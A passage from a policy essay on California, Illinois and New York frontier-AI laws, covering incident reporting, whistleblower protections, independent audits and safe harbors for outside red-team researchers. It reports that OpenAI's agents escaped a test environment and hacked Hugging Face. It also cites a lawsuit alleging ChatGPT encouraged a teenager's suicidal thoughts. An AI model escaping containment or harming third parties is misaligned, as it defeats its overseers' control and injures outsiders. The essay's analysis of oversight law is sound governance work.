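Some critics share SB 53's aims but think it does too little to achieve them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

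Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, adds that developers write most of the disclosures themselves and that California law sets no safety standard a frontier model must meet before release. Harms-focused and safety-focused groups could agree on disclosure partly because it left open how safe a model has to be and what it has to be safe from.

The first serious test of SB 53 came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had been running an internal evaluation, KQED reported. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called it the first very big example of a highly capable model escaping in a way that harmed a third party. But state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI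 hacks*). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

One of the September concessions that made SB 53 easier to pass may also have left the state without a right to information about the kind of event the law was meant to reveal. The July text counted a loss of control that damaged property as an incident, but the final text counts only one that causes death or injury. The state would have had a better case for demanding a report under the earlier wording.

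*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but agrees that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Its writers know the law well and are not entirely independent of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the governor's working group and now works at Anthropic, and another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

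Figures on compliance are scarce. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary of incidents until January 2027, and it will be anonymized, so readers won't learn which companies reported what. The summaries on internal use will stay confidential. For now, a consumer group or a union can compare a company's published framework with its published reports, but can't see whether either matches what the company does.

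Newsom responded to the hack faster than he is known to have responded to any report under SB 53. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered agencies to draft new safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047. According to Moses, he used the order to ask for recommendations on independent verification, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. Two months later his office released its next steps toward mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

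## Protection for whistleblowers

Usually only people inside an AI company can tell whether it keeps the promises in its safety framework. Safety-focused organizations want the law to protect these insiders because insiders may be the first to notice a dangerous model. Whistleblower groups and unions fought employer retaliation long before AI companies existed, and they could support the same protection without deciding whether bias or catastrophe matters more.

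### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. It does not protect employees who report something dangerous but legal. That limit matters more in AI than in an industry like aviation, where a dangerous act usually breaks some detailed safety rule. For example, Newsom's working group warned that a company's release of a model without following its own safety policy might be clearly risky without violating any law, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of SB 53.

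Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit as a governance researcher at OpenAI in 2024, described a similar case. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he said that Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model in 2022 without approval. Kokotajlo considered this a breach of internal safety protocols, which is not in itself illegal.

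Contracts add to the problem. Non-disclosure agreements forbid employees to reveal confidential information, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticize the company, even using public facts.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that existing protections were robust and that SB 53 would rewrite them for a single industry. They cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the state law covers dangers to workers, and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud against investors. Neither would obviously help an engineer who fears that a model that breaks no law could help strangers make a pathogen. The groups' point about vagueness was stronger. Researchers often disagree about how risky an experiment is, and with a rule tied to illegal acts, people at least know which reports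 are protected.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose stock options that could be worth millions of dollars. On 18 May Sam Altman said he was "embarrassed" that the company could have taken back equity people had already earned and promised to change the agreement, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI later said it had removed the non-disparagement terms. In July a group of former employees still asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements.

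On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that insiders are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while governments don't oversee them. They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, and that ordinary whistleblower laws fell short because many of the risks were not yet regulated. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, which fits their claim that they feared retaliation.

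The signers asked companies, rather than legislators, for four promises:

1. Not to ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
2. To give current and former employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. To let employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

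The fourth commitment is the most demanding for a company, though the signers agreed that employees should try the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed.

Their list of risks includes deeper inequality, misinformation and human extinction, so it covers some concerns of harms-focused organizations too. But the three outside endorsers, Bengio, Hinton and Russell, were all known for warning of catastrophe.

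The signers acknowledged that others had spoken up before them. According to The Markup, Google employees had called for better protection in 2021, after the company fired Gebru and Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team and had co-written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Also in 2021, Ifeoma Ozoma, who wrote a handbook for technology whistleblowers, co-sponsored California's Silenced No More Act, which lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Campaigners against discrimination had therefore already won a law against silencing agreements, although it covered how companies treat their workers, not how their products affect other people.

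SB 1047 was before the Assembly's privacy committee when the letter appeared. Two weeks later the committee recommended wider whistleblower protections, and legislators added them. The bill would have let employees tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a model capable of critical harm, and would also have protected contractors. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said she had helped add the protections because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements. Given her explanation, the letter, or the reporting on OpenAI just before it, probably influenced the bill.

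Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about SB 1047 but said little in them about whistleblowers. The whistleblower protections were probably not what they most disliked, and Wiener was able to bring them back in SB 53 after the veto. In September 2024 another signer, William Saunders, argued for whistleblower protections in his testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee and attached the letter he had signed (Saunders 2024).

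### What the state laws protect

California's SB 53 became law in 2025, and Illinois copied most of its whistleblower clause into SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table compares the California clause, as published by FindLaw, with the clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

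| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The same |
| What they may report | A catastrophic risk that seriously and specifically endangers the public, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The same danger, or any violation of the act |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The same, plus the state's emergency management agency |
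| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and attorney's fees | None in the clause itself |

In California, an employee who sues must show that reporting the danger probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. Both laws also require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the reporting employee every month, and inform directors and officers every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

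The Illinois act, SB 315, gives individuals no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations that carry fines. A dismissed employee would probably have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader than the new clause and already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 315 mainly adds the internal reporting channel and a duty to tell employees about their rights.

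New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause, although the version that legislators passed in June 2025 protected employees and contractors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* shows that this law also protects former employees and individual contractors. A freelance tester may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

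The whistleblower clause in California's SB 53 originally covered contractors, but legislators removed them in September 2025. The committee warned that this left third parties unprotected, including auditors and red-teamers (who attack a model to find its faults). *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) still lists contractors among the people SB 53 protects. The same gap is more awkward in Illinois, where SB 315 requires annual outside audits but its whistleblower clause covers only the developer's employees.

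SB 53's high threshold for a catastrophic risk is another problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Nobody can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident that precisely, so a cautious employee may decide not to report a risk. The labor commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with over $500 million in revenue, though a lawsuit could cost it more.

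Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or damages and lets companies force disputes into private arbitration. Luskin concludes that the law's qualifications make it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. That is too harsh, because SB 53 also helps employees indirectly. It makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published safety framework, so any of the developer's employees can report a violation under section 1102.5, whatever their job and however few people are in danger. If a framework required approval before a release like the one Kokotajlo described, an employee could report the company for skipping it. However, companies write their own frameworks and can weaken this protection by promising less.

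It is too early to say whether employees use these rights. The attorney general's first anonymized summary of their reports is due in January 2027.

### The federal bill and its supporters

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, whose other early sponsors were Democrats.

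The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. An AI violation is a breach of federal law involving AI or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second definition therefore fills the gap that the "Right to Warn" signers described, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Whistleblowers could report to their employer, a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress, and the bill would void agreements that force them into arbitration.

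*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) warns that the act could leave out both evaluators whom companies hire to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Twenty-two organizations backed the bill in June 2025. Five work on whistleblowing or fraud, including the Government Accountability Project and the National Whistleblower Center. The National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA are labor groups, while the National Consumers League, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology work on consumer or digital rights. The Secure AI Project was the only clearly safety-focused group, although Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also work on catastrophic risk. The bill's supporters lean more toward labor and consumer protection than SB 53's did.

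Those groups had their own reasons to join. Labor lawyers object when an employer punishes a worker for reporting a problem, whatever the problem is. Groups that protect journalists' sources object to contracts that keep sources quiet. They could all support the bill without believing that AI might cause human extinction, and it would serve safety groups just as well if it also protected people who reported fraud.

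Whistleblower groups also have reason to defend other AI laws, because many whistleblower protections cover only reports of illegal acts. In December 2025, ten organizations, five of which had backed the federal bill, made this point to congressional leaders in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). If Congress preempted state AI laws, they wrote, employees would still have the right to report violations, but the laws themselves would no longer exist. They defended rules on employment, housing and children as well as SB 53. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Russell signed as individuals.

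The ten organizations also said they strongly supported the federal bill but would oppose any deal that traded state AI laws for it. This suggests a firmer alliance than a shared signature usually does, though such a deal is easier to refuse before anyone offers it.

The bill has stalled despite support from both parties. By June 2026 it had gained only one more Senate cosponsor, and just one of the 23 members of the committee responsible for it had signed on, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It was still in committee in July. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

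### Reports of bias and harm to consumers

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer finds that the company's model rejects qualified Black job applicants. SB 53's special clause doesn't help, because biased hiring is not a catastrophic risk. But the engineer can report it under section 1102.5, because hiring discrimination is already illegal. The federal bill would also apply if the bias violated federal civil-rights law, but perhaps not if it violated only a state law on algorithms. Older law protects this engineer better than it protects a colleague worried about a legal but dangerous model, so harms-focused organizations had less to gain from SB 53's clause.

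Reports of harm to consumers are harder to protect, because much of that harm is legal or in dispute. The December letter cites Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI's systems reportedly detected warning signs. The ten organizations wrote that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company, and that state laws are meant to close this gap. SB 53 doesn't close it, since one death is far below its threshold. An employee in Illinois or New York would have a better claim under those states' general laws, and the federal bill might also apply.

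The letter's other example is Meta's internal guidelines, which allowed chatbots to have romantic and sensual conversations with minors. The public learned of them because someone gave documents to the media. Neither SB 53's clause nor the federal bill protects disclosures to journalists, though the "Right to Warn" signers had asked for a right to go public when other processes fail. California could help both kinds of organization by extending section 1102.5 to cover any substantial danger to public health or safety, which the general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois already cover. That would protect reports about a chatbot that endangers teenagers as well as reports about a model that helps make weapons, and legislators wouldn't need to set a minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

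## Mandatory independent audits

An independent audit sends in an outsider whether or not anyone has complained, while a whistleblower law helps only if someone inside the company notices a problem and is willing to risk a career by reporting it. Harms-focused and safety-focused organizations both ask for audits, but they often want different kinds. A bias audit tests how a finished tool treats different groups of people, while a safety audit of a frontier developer checks how the company manages catastrophic risks.

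### Bias audits and safety audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-known American law on bias audits. It bars employers from using certain software to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If the software selects half of the men and 40 percent of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the software, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

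The table compares this audit with the one that Illinois will require of frontier developers under SB 315.

| | New York City bias audit | Illinois safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity | Whether the developer follows the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure |
| Standard | A formula set by the city, with no pass mark | The law and the developer's own framework |
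| Who hires the auditor | The employer or the software's vendor | The developer |
| Who sees the result | The public sees a summary | The public and the state see a redacted report |

Few New York employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and those with bad impact ratios have an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't.

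In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* reported that New York City's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Frontier laws are less exposed to this problem because they apply to a few companies identified by computing power and revenue. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations, though analysts expect more than 200 by 2030. Illinois will also publish a list of the large developers registered with the state, so a missing audit report should be easy to notice. But a frontier developer writes much of the standard for its own audit, whereas New York's auditors apply a formula that the employer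 can't change.

### The audit clause in California

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the proposed Frontier Model Division to accredit these auditors. The state would have controlled who could perform the audits, and an auditor could have held up a release by withholding the certificate.

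In August, legislators removed the proposed Division from the bill, along with its accreditation system. A later version of the bill instead required annual compliance audits from 2026, two years sooner than the earlier plan, but the auditor could no longer delay a release.

The audits proposed in SB 53 were more limited. In July 2025 the committee added a requirement for annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, in line with the recommendation of Newsom's working group to use outside assessors. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give AI auditing, which the committee called a nascent industry, time to grow. Legislators deleted the requirement in September, according to the committee's later analysis.

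### What Illinois requires

Illinois took up the clause the following spring. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May 2026 and the House 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The audit requirement covers the same large developers as SB 53, those with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework also begins in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) suggests that developers conduct a trial audit before 2028.

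Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks whether the company has published a framework and followed it, made the required disclosures about new models, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company must provide all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but it can require auditors to read those documents on its premises and forbid note-taking. The auditor must sign a report stating whether the company has substantially complied, explaining any serious departures, assessing the company's internal controls, and disclosing conflicts of interest.

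The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Regulators may therefore be unable to read the passages that matter most to them, unless the attorney general can obtain those passages through an investigation or a lawsuit.

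A company that does not get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical audit report carries no penalty in itself, but violating the framework does, so an auditor who finds a serious breach gives the attorney general a starting point for enforcement.

Illinois was the first state to enact an annual audit requirement for frontier developers. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York already required a single audit when a developer became large enough to fall under its law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and DLA Piper treat the audit requirement as unique to Illinois, and the law firms are probably right.

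### Who campaigned for the Illinois audits

The Secure AI Project, the safety group that had co-sponsored SB 53, was the campaign's most visible nonprofit. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, testified for SB 315 and helped shape it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill and hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. After the signing, the Illinois Senate Democrats quoted a supporter from the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants more openness about AI.

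Neither that announcement nor the main press reports on the bill name a union, civil-rights organization or privacy group among its supporters. This is weaker evidence than a California committee's register, because reporters quote only a few of those who take a position. In Illinois, groups can record their positions on witness slips without testifying, so some rights or labor groups may have supported the bill without announcing it. Judging by public statements, though, the campaign consisted mainly of a safety group and AI companies, and was much narrower than the one for SB 53.

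One reason may be that legislators removed the part of the frontier bill that child-safety groups had most reason to fight for, its child-protection rules. A House bill by Representative Daniel Didech would have required large AI companies to report safety incidents involving children and to write a child-protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026) reports that Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version, then switched to SB 315 after negotiations produced what she called "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic supported both Didech's stricter bill and SB 315, so it is unlikely to have insisted on dropping the child-protection rules. SB 315 was part of a package of eight AI bills, so legislators could still address children's safety elsewhere.

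The companies had more influence over the audit clause. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the final Senate amendments drew on requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments specified who could conduct an audit and what it should cover, protected proprietary information, and postponed the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic therefore helped write the rules for its own audits, though it isn't clear which changes it requested.

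Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, complained that the audits departed from the goal of having three states follow the same framework. OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted a common standard, but they accepted an audit requirement that California and New York had not imposed. The companies it would bind supported Didech's and Edly-Allen's requirement, which makes the near-unanimous votes less surprising.

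### Auditors chosen and paid by the companies

The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to rehire it the next year. An auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

Financial auditing has the same weakness. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to register and inspect the accounting firms that audit public companies. SB 1047's accreditation system would have given California some of that control over AI auditors. Illinois has no such system, and its law doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically.

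Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired California's Assembly privacy committee, proposed a partial remedy in AB 1405. The bill would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency and give it details about themselves and their methods, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*. People could report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency would keep the reports while the auditor was enrolled and for ten years afterward, and could share them with other agencies. This would make it harder for an auditor with a bad record to start over with a new client. But enrollment doesn't prove competence, and the developer would still choose which auditor to hire.

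A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would go further by having the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire for audits, DLA Piper reports. Auditors could lose their licenses, which would give them a reason not to be too lenient. Companies could still look for the least demanding auditor, so much would depend on how strictly the government supervised auditors. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study whether such a system is feasible. A call for mandatory federal audits followed in September 2026.

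### Standards that don't exist yet

Business groups focused on the more immediate problem of whether anyone could carry out the audits. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) called the requirement impossible to meet because there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues” this session* (2026) reports that an opponent told a House hearing the bill made companies hire "auditors who don't exist". Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026) reports that Kudon made the same point about accreditation.

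The law's wording partly supports them. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but while accounting has an established body of such rules, frontier safety has nothing comparable. An early version was even looser, and John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said he saw nothing in it to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. The amended bill requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. Curran later became a co-sponsor.

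Didech answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). That is a fair answer for much of what Illinois requires, because an accounting firm knows how to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept records, and got the right people to approve a release. The answer is less convincing for technical judgments, such as whether a test for AI help with biological weapons was any good. The lack of standards is therefore a stronger objection to auditing safety itself than to Illinois's compliance audits.

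Waiting for the profession to mature also has a drawback, because few firms will train auditors for work that nobody has to buy. The 2028 start gives firms about eighteen months from the signing to prepare, compared with more than four years under California's abandoned clause.

Some people have begun to write the missing standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to develop frontier auditing without selling audits itself. The institute's *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, based on how much access auditors get and how far others can rely on their conclusions. The highest level is meant to be strong enough for agreements between rival countries. Illinois doesn't specify how much assurance its audits must provide, so two companies could both comply even if one audit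 was much less thorough than the other.

Kudon's other objection, that start-ups would have to pay for audits, is mostly wrong. A small company that modifies a powerful open model might count as a frontier developer, because the law counts the computing used for both the original model and the changes. But without $500 million in revenue, it would have only lighter duties, such as publishing basic facts about the model and reporting serious incidents. Kudon replied that $500 million is becoming an ordinary sum for an AI company, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

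### Following a bad plan

Even a competent, independent auditor would mainly check whether a company did what it said it would do. Wisor, who campaigned for the law, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework, pass its audit, and still release something risky. The law firm Akerman similarly concludes that Illinois leaves it to the public and others to judge whether a company's protocols are good enough. Wisor wants outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and help judge whether a model is ready for release. His proposal is closer to SB 1047's certificate than to anything now in force.

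Audits could also make the frameworks worse by encouraging companies to make vaguer promises. If a company promises to run a particular test before every release, an auditor can establish that it skipped the test, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is much safer for the company. Illinois, like California, lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how strict the framework must be. Developers still have to publish and justify important changes, so outsiders can at least see when a company has weakened its promises.

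Illinois's law still improves on California's. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, stresses that companies in Illinois must let someone else confirm that they keep their own commitments. An Illinois auditor can see the records behind a company's published documents, which outsiders in California can't. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Schweikert that such requirements should be a foundation, and worried that modest standards might become the long-term norm.

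Harms-focused organizations have another reason to be disappointed, because the frameworks, like those under SB 53, cover only catastrophic risk. Legislators could also require a bias audit, but New York City's experience suggests that they would need to specify which tools it covers and assign someone to check compliance.

AB 1405 may be easier for both kinds of organization to support. Its registry would cover auditors for any state-required independent audit of an AI system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. The registry would apply equally to someone testing hiring software for bias and someone checking a frontier developer's safety records, so supporters wouldn't have to agree on which audit matters more.

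## Legal protection for outside researchers who test AI systems

Unlike auditors, many of the people who find faults in AI models test them without asking the company's permission. They are academics, journalists or artists, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. Harms-focused and safety-focused organizations both use their findings, so both have reason to want these testers protected. Judging by the public record, though, researchers and computer-security groups have done most of the campaigning for it.

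### Testing without an invitation

AI companies' terms of service contractually bind customers to usage policies that prohibit requests for things such as hate speech or help with weapons. Testing whether a model will produce hate speech usually requires asking for some, which breaks the contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its images copied existing works, and gave no warning or reason.

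Two federal laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or goes beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets a company sue someone who gets around a technical lock on a copyrighted work. Both laws also carry criminal penalties in some cases.

People who study discrimination faced this problem before ChatGPT existed. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of four researchers who wanted to use fake profiles to test whether job and housing sites hid listings from people because of race or gender. The researchers feared prosecution because their work might break the sites' terms of service. In 2020 the judge concluded that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime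 under the computer-fraud law. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Prosecution has therefore become less likely, but the department's policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover research into whether a model scores Black applicants lower.

Researchers who test for bias and those who test for dangerous capabilities work under the same contract, and a company can suspend either, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Some bias tests, however, such as comparing the career advice a model gives to men and women, need no forbidden content, though they may need more queries than the company allows. A company also has better grounds for stopping a stranger who asks about pathogens than one who tests for bias.

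Nobody knows how much research these risks prevent. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions with colleagues, some of whom chose milder subjects or shared sensitive findings only with people they knew. Longpre et al. acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone too worried to do such research at all.

### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and his co-authors asked companies for two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorized under the computer-fraud law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive the terms that forbid such testing. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for 90 days, respect other people's privacy, and avoid harming users.

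The company could not be the only judge of good faith, since it might then withdraw its promise from anyone who embarrassed it. The promise also could not protect anyone from prosecution, so testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children would remain legally dangerous.

A technical safe harbor would protect the researcher's account. In one version, universities or nonprofits would decide who gets access and answer for any misuse by the people they approve. In another, researchers would register their plans in advance. If the company flagged an account, it would check the activity against the plan. If it still suspended the researcher, the researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The first version takes more power away from the company, unless the company works only with friendly institutions.

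When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in early 2024, they found little of either protection.

| Company | Legal protection beyond ordinary security research | Gives some reason for blocking a user | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for academic safety research, with unclear limits | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allows stress tests, but makes no explicit legal promise | No | No |
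| Google | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |

OpenAI added its protection for safety research after reading a draft of the paper, so the proposal had at least some effect. Anthropic and Meta protected security research but reserved the right to decide alone whether someone had acted in good faith. Researchers could avoid account suspensions by downloading Meta's Llama 2 and testing it on their own computers, which helps explain why so many studied it.

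The paper accompanied a March 2024 open letter that asked companies for both safe harbors. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to the Stanford HAI brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. The paper built on work from both sides. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, had called for a way to disclose algorithmic harms, and the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed giving outside researchers their own channel of access to frontier models. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the 2023 pause letter, co-wrote the paper, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, known for research on keeping AI systems under human control, gave feedback on it. These links show that people on both sides found the idea useful, but they don't show that their organizations campaigned for it together.

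### What happens to a reported flaw

A safe harbor lets someone look for a flaw, but the developer still has to hear about it and fix it. In their 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", Longpre, Ruth Appel and others proposed a standard report form, legal and technical safe harbors, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would keep a public record of known flaws and developers' efforts to fix them. Appel's main reason for having a center, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), is that models with similar training data or designs often share flaws. Longpre complained that people either emailed a developer privately and never heard what happened, or shamed the company on social media.

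The group then built a reporting tool, which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *FLARE-AI*. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Developers showed little sign of sharing reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

For example, a researcher might use the tool to report that a chatbot ranks job applicants lower when their names suggest that they are Black. The form's first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The researcher has no evidence that an employer has used the rankings and answers no to all three, so the flaw counts as a hazard rather than an incident. The form requires only six fields, but the researcher can add details that help a developer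 reproduce the problem, such as the model's version and whether it was accessed through a website or another product.

The tool then suggests recipients, such as the developer and a public database of AI incidents, and the researcher chooses who gets the report. If a rival's chatbot has the same flaw, the report can go to that company too. Under the 2025 proposal, the coordination center would also record what each company did about the flaw.

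If the researcher had instead found that the chatbot gave useful help with a weapon, the answer to the second question would be yes. The form would include more questions about possible attackers, and the recipients might include an organization that coordinates responses to security flaws. The rest of the process would be much the same, and the tool could not make the company fix the flaw in either case.

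When the tool launched in July 2026, most of the routing did not work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that the tool was a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them.

### The copyright petition

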